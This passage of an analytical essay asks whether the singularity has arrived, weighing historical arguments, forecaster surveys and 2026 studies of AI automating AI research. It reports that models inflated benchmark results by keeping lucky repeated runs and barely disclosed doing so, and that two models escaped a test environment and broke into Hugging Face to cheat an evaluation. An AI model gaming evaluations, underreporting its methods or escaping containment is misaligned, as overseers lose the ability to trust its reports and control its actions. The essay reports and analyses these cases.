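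Evans and his co-authors go further than Cascio, Flake or Curtis did. "In a very real sense," they write, "the intelligence explosion is already here". They see it in the debates inside reasoning models, people working with AI, groups of AI agents that copy themselves and collaborate, and new questions about how to govern all this. They do not list open-source software or scientific publication.

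Their history is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only a single mind can be intelligent, but it gives much weaker support to the already-here claim. Evans and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for the appearance of a new kind of collective, while Good used it for machines that design better machines. In the first sense, explosions have happened several times, and people could still understand and direct much of what followed. The scribe's ignorance also does not show that the grain system was beyond human understanding, since an official with access to all the accounts might have explained it.

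The history also provides little evidence about whether adding more people to an existing network makes it more intelligent. A study of large scientific fields by Johan Chu and James Evans, one of the three, suggests that a larger community may even absorb new ideas less well.

### Which meanings of "greater than human" fit

| Meaning of "greater than human" | Does the network qualify? | Evidence |
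|---|---|---|
| It produces what no individual could produce alone | Yes | Wikipedia and the Linux kernel |
| It solves some problems faster than its members would separately | Yes, if they can divide the work | The Polymath proof and the refinement of Zhang's method |
| It has ideas that no human could have or follow | No | Individuals found the main ideas, and members could check the results |
| It vastly outperforms every current system | No | Existing networks are among the current systems |
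| It acts as one entity with its own aims | No | Contributors have different aims and can take the code elsewhere |

The network qualifies as a greater-than-human intelligence in the two senses that also fit a large library staff or a medieval cathedral workshop, but Vinge required more than that. When he wrote his essay, scientists had been publishing for more than three centuries, the internet was spreading, and programmers were sharing Linux online. He called the internet's power "vastly underestimated", yet he still treated the network's waking up as a future event.

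## Whether the future has become unpredictable

Vinge's definition of the singularity requires both greater-than-human intelligence and a loss of foresight. Networks of programmers and scientists do not meet the first condition, but someone who thinks the singularity is already here could argue that the second has been met. People produce code and papers faster than anyone can read them, so perhaps nobody can predict far ahead any more.

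### Three kinds of unpredictability

The mildest kind of unpredictability is that people cannot forecast the future in detail. In 1995, a well-informed person could expect cheaper computers and many more people online, but not that volunteers would write the world's largest encyclopedia. A future can also be impossible to forecast even in outline, so that nobody has good reason to think one broad outcome more likely than another. Or it can be impossible to understand for the people living through it. A dog may notice that its owners are tense about remortgaging their house, but it cannot understand what a mortgage is, even if someone explains it.

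Ordinary fast change is enough to make detailed forecasts unreliable. Suppose a forecaster knows only that an industry will grow by 3 to 5 per cent a year. After ten years it will be 1.3 to 1.6 times its present size, which is precise enough for most plans. If the range is 30 to 50 per cent, it will be 14 to 58 times its present size, which is too uncertain for deciding how many factories to build. The growth rate is proportionally no more uncertain than before, and no superhuman mind is involved. Even so, the forecaster still knows that the industry will be far larger.

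Vinge meant the two stronger kinds of unpredictability. He described a point at which "our old models must be discarded". In his account, science-fiction writers could once set worlds beyond human understanding millions of years in the future. Then galactic empires seemed to belong to beings greater than humans, and by 1993 even interplanetary empires did. Vinge also expected the triggering event to surprise people, perhaps including the researchers responsible. But a surprise about timing is only a failure to predict a detail, and inventors have often misjudged their own inventions.

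### Shalizi's industrial singularity

The break in history that Ulam reported need not involve superhuman minds, and some writers think it has already happened. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) says that the singularity was the industrial revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. (In physics, a past light cone contains every event that could have influenced the present.) He lists six features of a singularity and says that the industrial revolution had all of them.

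He begins with technology that grows exponentially but that even geniuses cannot extrapolate far ahead. The growth is real. Scientific publications, for example, grew faster between 1815 and 1881 than in any later period that Bornmann and colleagues identified. But the unpredictability was mostly mild. Someone who saw an early railway could expect more railways without foreseeing suburbs or standard time.

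His next and strongest point is a disorienting transformation of human life, including ecology, mentality and social organization. In 1750 most people lived off the land. By 1918 Britain was a country of city dwellers who worked for wages, kept time by the clock and breathed coal smoke.

The claim that old constraints on space and time have ended is nearly as easy to accept. News took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamship before engineers laid a lasting telegraph cable in 1866, and minutes afterwards.

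Shalizi also checks off "embrace of the fusion of humanity and machines", which is harder to accept. Factory workers had to keep pace with machines, but few embraced doing so. The Italian Futurists celebrated the union of man and machine before the First World War, but they were a small group of artists, and the fusion they celebrated was metaphorical.

In the last two items, Shalizi describes vast, inhuman systems that process information and control people, and their drive to absorb more of the world. He means markets and bureaucracies, which he thinks treat people as disposable, including the people who make them up. He avoids the words "agenda" and "purpose" because he thinks these systems are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". The nineteenth-century changes he describes therefore don't qualify as a singularity in Vinge's sense, which requires greater-than-human intelligence.

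Open source and the internet do better than industrialization on some of these items and worse on others.

| Shalizi's item | Industrialization by 1918 | Open source and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth that defeats extrapolation | Yes, though people could foresee the outline | Yes, at much higher percentage rates, with the same qualification |
| Transformation of ecology, mentality and social organization | Yes, in most of daily life in industrial countries | Partly, mainly in how people communicate, work and spend their attention |
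| Old limits of space and time removed | Messages crossed oceans in minutes | Messages carry vastly more information and cost almost nothing |
| Fusion of people and machines | Only as a metaphor | Closer, since billions of people carry a networked computer |
| Inhuman systems of information and control | Markets and bureaucracies | Large online platforms, but hardly open source, whose contributors can leave or fork the code |
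| A drive to expand | Markets and empires drew in most of the world | Most people are online, and some licences pass their terms on to every modified version |

The internet is ahead of industrialization on speed and closeness to machines, but behind on the transformation of human life, which matters most for von Neumann's remark. A supporter of the already-here claim could fairly answer that the comparison is too early, since someone applying the checklist to Britain in 1790, a few decades into industrialization, would have ticked very little. But that answer defends a claim about the future rather than the claim that the singularity is already here.

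### A classification or a joke

Shalizi calls his idea a "semi-crank pet notion" and ends by asking why science fiction keeps placing in the future something so visible in the past. Some economists have taken the post at face value, though it could easily be read as a joke about loose definitions. The economist J. W. Mason, in *The Singularity Is Over*, writes that Shalizi "gets it exactly right". The economic historian Brad DeLong uses the idea to introduce a history of the modern economy, in which the industrial revolution opened up the possibilities between 1750 and 1870 and the following 140 years set the patterns of modern life. He writes that even in the oldest professions, an ancestor would find the working day almost unrecognizable. But DeLong's second stage runs to 2010, more than ninety years after Shalizi's singularity ended. Such a large disagreement over the end date, between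 two writers sympathetic to the same idea, suggests a long transformation without a sharp boundary.

*The Singularity is Here* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Perell starts from a dictionary definition of the singularity, in which artificial intelligence and other technologies bring dramatic and irreversible change. He removes artificial intelligence from the definition and finds that the singularity began with the industrial revolution, a conclusion that depends mostly on that removal.

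The New Atlantis replied to Shalizi that a singularity cannot be the one its believers hope for if it can happen unnoticed or if people can debate whether it happened: "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all." (The eschaton is the end of the world in Christian theology.) This is a good point about the believers' hopes, but whether people recognized a singularity is a poor test of whether one happened. People in the nineteenth century noticed that their world was changing and argued about it constantly, but they had no reason to call it a singularity.

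If a singularity is a break after which human affairs cannot continue in their old form, industrialization is the best candidate in recorded history, and open source is a late episode in its aftermath. Shalizi's argument is best read as a serious classification under that definition, and as a demonstration that the definition fails for anyone who wants it to single out the present. If a singularity also requires superhuman intelligence, neither industrialization nor open source qualifies. The claim that the singularity is already here needs a definition that open source meets and the steam age does not, and Shalizi's checklist does not provide one.

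### The horizon that moves

Kelly's complaint about exponential graphs, that the steep part always seems to be about now, also applies to foresight. People in each generation see rapid change ahead and slow change behind. *Singularity is Near* (amitp, 2005) quotes a blog comment in which the investor Steve Jurvetson made this point, writing that for almost any issue, the bend in the curve seems to lie in the recent past, with flat history before it.

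Habit makes past technological change easier to overlook. The Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* borrows the conservationists' term "shifting baselines", which describes how a young fisherwoman does not know how small her catch is compared with those of earlier times. People wake to an electric alarm, drink machine-made coffee and eat cereal harvested by semi-autonomous combines, but they hardly notice the machines involved. They worry about the shrinking number of tasks that machines still do badly.

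If the limit of foresight recedes as we approach it, like the horizon, nobody ever crosses it, so crossing it cannot be an event that has already happened. Kelly reposted his essay after twenty years because people still believed they were living through a singularity, which he calls "an ongoing illusion".

Yet Kelly accepts that great transitions occur. In *The Technium* he argues that people cannot perceive them from inside. He imagines a caveman who tells his friends that they are *talking*, but they ignore the remark and ask about his food. Kelly thinks language was "a singularity of sorts" that its speakers acquired too gradually to notice. The technology writer Esther Dyson compared such a transition to waking up, which makes sense only afterwards.

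If people inside a transition cannot detect it, supporters of the claim that the singularity is already here cannot have detected it either. They could say that a transition is under way and nobody can see it yet, but that defence would work equally well for a transition that had begun in 1950, or for one that was not happening at all.

Kurzweil (2006) gives a better reply in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He agrees that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but argues that the level the curve has reached is what matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, also in three doublings, and the consequences were far greater. Kurzweil also rejects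 extending his graph of historical events to the present day, because a straight line cannot be extended that way when both axes are logarithmic.

A reader of Kelly's newsletter makes a related objection. In a phase transition, the rules change abruptly even though the underlying quantity changes smoothly. A pond cooling by one degree an hour stays liquid from 5 degrees to 1, and then it freezes. A graph of the temperature would show no special point, even though a boat could no longer cross the pond once it froze.

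These replies succeed when someone specifies in advance the level at which the rules change. Good specifies a machine that outdoes people at designing machines, and Vinge specifies an intelligence greater than any human's. Redrawing a graph does not change when either event happens. The claim that the singularity is already here specifies no such level of code, papers or contributors, so the moving-horizon objection still applies to it.

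Kurzweil's reply also weakens his own definition. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past, but says people can still use their intelligence to make meaningful statements about life after it. So he holds that the future beyond the singularity is hard to forecast, a much weaker claim than Vinge's that it lies behind an opaque wall.

### Three travellers

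A thought experiment helps to separate the unexpected from the unintelligible. Move an educated adult forward fifty years and provide a patient guide for a month. Anything that still makes no sense at the end of the month counts as unintelligible. (Scott Aaronson has a shorter version, in which someone sends today's news back twenty years.)

A Londoner transported from 1750 to 1800 would already know steam engines, which had pumped water out of mines for decades. By 1800 the engines were better and some drove machinery. Balloons had carried people into the air, and a country doctor was protecting patients from smallpox by giving them cowpox. She would find the politics harder to believe, because the American colonies had left the empire and the French had executed their king. Most people still farmed, and nobody travelled overland faster than a horse. Only Alessandro Volta's new battery would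 mystify her, and people in 1800 could not properly explain it either.

A traveller from 1900 has a much harder month in 1950. People fly across oceans, listen to voices from other continents and recover from infections that used to kill them. Two world wars have destroyed several empires, and India governs itself. The guide can explain all this, but the atomic bomb is harder to explain. The traveller will understand immediately that one bomb can destroy a city, but to understand why a few kilograms of metal can do it, he needs physics that did not exist when he left. A good student could still learn that physics, as thousands had by 1950.

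A traveller from 1975 would find a kitchen in 2025 familiar. She would also recognise cars, jets, televisions and antibiotics, and airliners now cross the Atlantic more slowly than Concorde did from 1976. Mobile phones would astonish her, but she could think of one as a telephone, a television and a computer in a single device. She might find it implausible that so many people gave away their work on Wikipedia and Linux, but she could understand both projects, since programmers she knew in 1975 also shared code.

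The thing she is most likely to find unintelligible is a computer program that discusses her questions in fluent English, although she has met the idea in films. If she asks how the program arrived at a particular answer, the guide can describe how engineers trained it but can't trace every step. That is a real gap in understanding, but it has precedents such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about seventy years before anyone found out how it worked.

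On this test, the period from 1900 to 1950 brought a greater break than the fifty years in which open source and the internet developed. The judgement is partly subjective, and a traveller who cared more about information than about war or medicine might reverse it. But none of the three travellers would find the future nearly as incomprehensible as a dog finds a mortgage.

The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson tells a true story that comes close to the experiment. Near the end of her life, his mother's mind wandered, and she became once again the little girl who had marvelled at the tenor Enrico Caruso's voice. One night Bisson drove her around her small town's new bypass, past Walmart and McDonald's, with Elvis on the radio twenty years after his death. Bisson's wife rang the car phone to remind him about ice cream. His mother looked around in delight and asked, "What happened here?"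 Bisson's answer is that the singularity happened. But a child who knew about recorded singers, shops and telephones could have understood everything in the story with a little help.

### What forecasters disagree about

If people had reached a prediction horizon, it should show in what informed forecasters say and in how accurate their forecasts turn out to be. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, together with "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

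Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the experts' median date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it comes after 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. These dates are for the panel's agreement, so the system itself could arrive earlier.

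The panel also rated how much AI would matter by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that it would matter as much as electricity, 24 per cent as much as agriculture and 11 per cent as much as the rise of humans. Vinge also used the rise of humans as his comparison, so the experts took the kind of change he described seriously but thought it unlikely by 2040.

One of the panel's short-term forecasts nearly came true before the survey closed. METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, measures the length of software tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the tasks take people. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. The forecasters were right about the direction of the change and roughly right about its size, and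 missed only its speed.

Anthropic's surveys from August 2026 show a wider gap. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91 per cent of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their present work by then. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the sample as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. It adds that, in Anthropic's economic model, their answers imply median American growth in 2030 of 5.4 per cent for the public and 17.1 per cent for the staff. The staff figure is close to the 20 per cent a year that Nordhaus would call a singularity.

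Staff see new models early but work for a company that sells them, so neither their knowledge nor their optimism settles who is right. The two groups held similar views of what AI could already do and of how automation in their own jobs would relate to unemployment, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Specialists can also disagree about consequences. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, asked what would follow from several hypothetical results, because people drew such different conclusions from the same measurements.

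Wide disagreement shows that the evidence has not yet settled the question, but the question may still be answerable, and one of the groups may already be right. Long before the current models existed, Michael Nielsen calculated a range of reasonable probabilities in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He multiplied the chance of human-level AI within a century (10 to 90 per cent), the chance that it would then rapidly improve itself (10 to 90 per cent), and the chance that both would lead to an unrecognizable world (20 to 90 per cent). The result runs from 0.2 per cent to just over 70 per cent. He argued that anyone whose estimate fell far outside this range would be claiming to understand intelligence better than anybody did. People's ignorance of the mechanisms was enough to cause this much disagreement, without a superhuman mind making the future unpredictable.

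Individual forecasters also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers known for expecting AGI soon, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. People revise their forecasts like this when they are learning from noisy evidence, but at a true prediction horizon new evidence would give them no reason to revise them.

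Most of these forecasts are also about when powerful AI will arrive, whereas Vinge argued that we cannot foresee what happens afterwards. In 1993 he himself expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and in 2026 the median expert put a less demanding milestone 24 years away. A better test would compare the accuracy of forecasts made the same distance ahead, say five years, in each decade since the 1990s. If informed people could no longer foresee the future, their broad predictions would by now be no more accurate than chance.

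## Whether AI has begun to improve itself

Good's definition of a singularity depends on one activity, designing machines. In 2026, several research groups measured how much of that work AI can already do.

### Why open source and publication do not meet Good's definition

For decades, programmers have used software to produce its own replacement. They often write a new version of a compiler in the language it compiles, then translate it with the old one. If the new version produces faster programs, recompiling it with itself makes it run faster too, but recompiling it once more produces the same program. The speedup came from an idea that a programmer put into the source code, and further speedups require new ideas.

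Open source and science as a whole have the same limit. They depend on people to choose the problem, write the code or the paper, and judge whether the result is good enough to use, whereas the machines Good described would keep improving without people. Shared tools make this work easier, but if every contributor to Linux had taken 2015 off, the program would not have changed that year.

### From helping researchers to replacing them

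AI could take over these jobs gradually.

| Stage | Who chooses the problem | Who does the work | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source and science without AI | People | People | People |
| AI helps researchers | People | People, with AI writing code and running tests | People |
| AI does most of the research | People set the aims | AI | AI, with people checking |
| AI produces its successor without people | AI | AI | AI |

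A company can be at different stages in different parts of its work. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one, on a scale from 0 to 5.

In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of reaching the last stage by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. He defines this stage as an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously, and did not expect it in 2026. Good's intelligence explosion also requires the successor to be a better designer and to repeat the step. Clark warns that errors could accumulate over successive generations. If a method for keeping AI systems under control is 99.9 per cent accurate in each generation, it is 95 per cent accurate after 50 generations and about 61 per cent accurate after 500.

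In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna. Post-training teaches a model particular skills and behaviours after it has learned from a large amount of text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short prompt, and Sol found the settings, chose the chips, started the training and checked that it was running. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol had adapted them. He thought this had saved two senior researchers perhaps two weeks. That is a large saving, but the case falls short of the last stage because Luna was a lesser model than Sol and people had designed the method.

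Anthropic said in June that full self-improvement had not arrived, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. That percentage is weak evidence of who is in charge, however, because the few decisions people make may be the most important ones.

### How much faster AI research is going

The best evidence on speed comes from a study by METR, which Anthropic allowed to examine its internal data and interview its staff. Outsiders cannot fully check the study. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusions that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

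News reports took this to mean that AI had doubled the speed of AI research, which goes beyond the summary. AI doubled the pace only if it caused the whole increase. On a scale where the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, if AI caused just over half of the increase, the pace without it would have been nearly 1.5, so AI made research about a third faster.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump in capability and no other change of pace. The case for a sustained acceleration rests partly on internal models that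 the public has never used.

A single doubling of the pace doesn't show that it will keep rising. It is also unclear whether benchmark indices have units in which a doubling is meaningful.

The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research, much as human review does in programming. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who doubt forecasts of explosive progress, use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to make this point in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. If AI does half the work a hundred times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes just under twice as fast. If AI does nine tenths of the work at that speed, the project goes about nine times as fast, and the remaining tenth takes most of the time.

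### When somebody else sets the problem

AI does best when it has a clear score to improve. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. To separate this judgement from programming skill, they had the model under test describe each experiment in words, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the result. Each run allowed 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip.

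Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight problems like those AI companies work on, such as choosing training data, and kept the details secret so that no model could have learned the answers. They also recruited 24 human experts. At least two experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the standard with less than half the computing, a ratio of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The computing ratio for the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every three months after that. This acceleration began within weeks of the surge in preprints that Contaldi found.

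A second measure from the same runs, the quality of the final result regardless of how much computing a model used, shows no acceleration. It doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, even though newer models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's score. The steeper trend also covers less than a year, or about three doublings.

To see whether the models had new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI compare 540 of the models' submissions with published research. None contained a component that was missing from the literature, and most of the better ones combined existing components. The human experts' submissions contained no invented components either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

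All eight problems came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' computing efficiency roughly halved. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never had to work with the scoring method hidden.

### When the answer is not known in advance

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which models had to invent a method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialist chips and a strong existing training method, but had no internet access. They had to match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

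After a correction for its slower training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. People therefore had to check everything, which took up some of the time AI was supposed to save.

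The training data of two newer models probably included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, and Claude Fable 5.1 abandoned an attempt to do so. Neither matched the original, so implementing the idea was difficult, as well as coming up with it.

This is a single task, and the standard was a published human success. Other human teams may have used as much computing on similar ideas and published nothing. A fairer comparison would give several teams the same budget and starting point, as Jaffe and Sherburn did.

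*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the most open-ended of the three studies, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and left them to decide what would count as an answer. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

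They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without human help on the research. They failed on judgement, though nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in technical errors. They began with ambitious ideas similar to the original researchers', dropped them after small, weak tests, and then built papers around negative results. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. When AI reviewers objected, the agents added caveats and kept going in the same direction.

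Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approaches. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

Opus 4.8 came close to the best human experts on TasteVal, with a ratio of 0.84. So the same model could choose experiments nearly as well as an expert when it had a score to improve, and still fail badly when it had to decide what would settle a question. Opus 5.5 is far more efficient on TasteVal, but we can't tell from that alone whether it would have written a better paper.

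Later results suggest the same conclusion. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential.

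How much this weakness matters depends on how AI research usually advances. Clark thinks it advances mostly by making a working system bigger and fixing what breaks, and only rarely through a new idea such as the transformer. If so, uncreative machines could advance the field, though more slowly than creative ones. Kapoor and Narayanan expect faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but doubt that it will amount to general self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic support Clark's view so far, because the pace increased while models were still poor at open-ended research. They do not show how far the field can advance this way before it needs a new idea.

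On this evidence, AI now does more than help with small tasks at leading AI companies, and it may already do most of the engineering work. People still do the most important part of choosing problems and judging results. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and no evidence since then shows a model producing a better successor without people.

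### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics gives a very different impression. In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. In August, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten other significant open problems. In September, an OpenAI model proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, a smooth flow pushed by a smooth external force can develop a singularity in finite time. The case without a force remained open. Aaronson (2026) lists these and other results in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* and reports that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof.

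In November, AI also proved a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis on the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. His post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* reports that human experts had gone through and understood the proof. In September, by contrast, he thought that probably nobody had yet read and understood the Navier–Stokes solution.

These proofs are more relevant to Vinge's definition than to Good's. They are strong evidence that machines now surpass people at proving theorems, which is one part of greater-than-human intelligence. But finding a counterexample does not make a model better at mathematics, because its internal settings do not change. Self-improvement would require a person or machine to use the result to build a better model.

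A program can check a formal proof, so engineers can automatically reward a model for correct proofs and train it to find more. Some theorems also lead to faster algorithms, which could make training cheaper. But most decisions about AI research can't be checked so quickly. For example, researchers may have to build a much larger model to learn whether a new training method still works at that size.

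### Claims that the singularity has begun

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the interview appeared days after two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent advances, including the break-in.

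The break-in shows that AI can pursue a goal in ways its developers did not intend. It does not show self-improvement, because the models did not change. Musk's statement is weak evidence for any particular date, because he already said much the same in January 2026 and has made similar remarks since 2017.

Altman had given a fuller account in June 2025, in a blog post called "The Gentle Singularity". He argued that the transformation would be gradual, as people grew used to one new ability after another. He called the use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without help. That is a fair description of what researchers have measured since, which does not yet amount to full recursive self-improvement.

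Aaronson offers a better argument. He once wrote an essay called *The Singularity Is Far*, but in September 2026 he wrote that the singularity "has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. He is sure that if he could send the news of the previous few weeks back twenty years, his younger self would agree that it looked like the beginning of an AI singularity.

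The test is useful because it holds people to a standard they accepted before they knew the outcome, so they can't dismiss each achievement as soon as a machine manages it. Aaronson recalls sceptics saying in 2006 that they would take the danger seriously once AI agents escaped containment and solved the most famous problems in mathematics, both of which have since happened.

But those sceptics described *warning signs* that would come before a runaway superintelligence. If the signs have appeared, the sceptics' old view implies that it is time to worry, not that the runaway has begun. People in the past could also be wrong about which abilities go together. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Had he heard then of Deep Blue's later victory over Kasparov, he would have wrongly concluded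 that general AI had arrived. Someone in 2006 might likewise have assumed that a machine able to solve the Navier–Stokes problem could run a research project from start to finish.

Open source does worse on Aaronson's test. A programmer told in 2000 how enormously Linux, online repositories and shared packages would spread by 2020 would have had little reason to call their growth a singularity, because she already knew versions of all three.

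### What the critics get right

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered Altman in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They attribute to Vinge a definition that requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and to improve itself repeatedly, and they argue that current AI does neither. A language model's settings are fixed once training ends, so it cannot learn while it runs. To make it more capable, people have to start another training run, though models may generate data or write code for it.

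The facts about fixed settings are correct, but a model with fixed settings could still design a successor, which is how Good's machines improve. Sol's work on Luna shows what some of the steps might look like. It matters more that people start the process, as they still did with Luna, whose post-training began with a researcher's prompt. But this is becoming less reassuring, because if a person types one sentence and AI does everything else, people do hardly any of the work.

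Their other argument is that human and machine intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale, so the question of which is greater "does not compute". If so, saying that machines have not surpassed people makes no more sense than saying that they have. The objection does not undermine Good's condition, because researchers can compare people and machines at a particular task without a general scale, as Jaffe and Sherburn did for choosing experiments.

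The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined "singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he considers several definitions and finds that none applies. People can still switch AI off, they have not merged with it, they can still see some way into the future, and no machine surpasses the best people at everything. By his count, AI could do at most two of the ten tasks on a list from an earlier bet about expert-level AI.

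On Good's definition, the measurements support Marcus, but some of his other evidence is irrelevant. He notes that companies which cut staff because of AI have been quietly rehiring, but an explosion in AI research could begin while customer service still needed people. The ability to switch a system off doesn't rule out Good's explosion either, since Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile. Marcus also predicts that no singularity will come this decade. He and Clark can both be right only if automated AI research arrives but leads to nothing dramatic.

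### Whether a singularity can be gradual

Much of this dispute is about what "singularity" means, and no measurement of AI research could settle that part. Bostrom says that AI shows the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, but that it cannot yet keep learning from experience, so every day is like a brilliant recruit's first day at work. Altman could accept nearly all of that and still call the present a singularity. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers to say that humanity is in the "foothills". Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, would require an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, which Good's definition does not require.

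Other differences are factual. Researchers can find out whether AI is responsible for most of the recent acceleration, whether models will learn to choose good problems, and whether returns to software research are high enough for runaway improvement. Someone who expects self-improvement to stall and someone who expects it within two years disagree about facts, regardless of whether they call the present a singularity.

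Because Good set no timetable, a singularity in his sense could be gradual. AI could take over AI research one task at a time over ten years, without any single newsworthy event. Vinge's condition could also be met gradually, as people understood less and less of what machines were doing. A commenter on *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* mocked the idea that speed is essential by asking whether a slightly slower explosion should count as an "intelligence gust of warm wind".

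Bostrom compares the change to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon notices nothing, though they can never return. The comparison helps Altman because it shows that life can stay ordinary after a decisive point has passed. But physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies, and Altman doesn't identify an equivalent point. Any new ability can therefore count as further proof that the singularity is under way, while delays are never evidence against it.

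A gradual process can still cross a definite threshold. In Good's definition, that threshold is the point at which AI systems design better AI systems without needing people. Altman's "gentle singularity" may turn out to be a good description of the approach to it. If progress stalled next year, though, historians would have no reason to say that a singularity had happened.

### What AI development owes to shared code and papers

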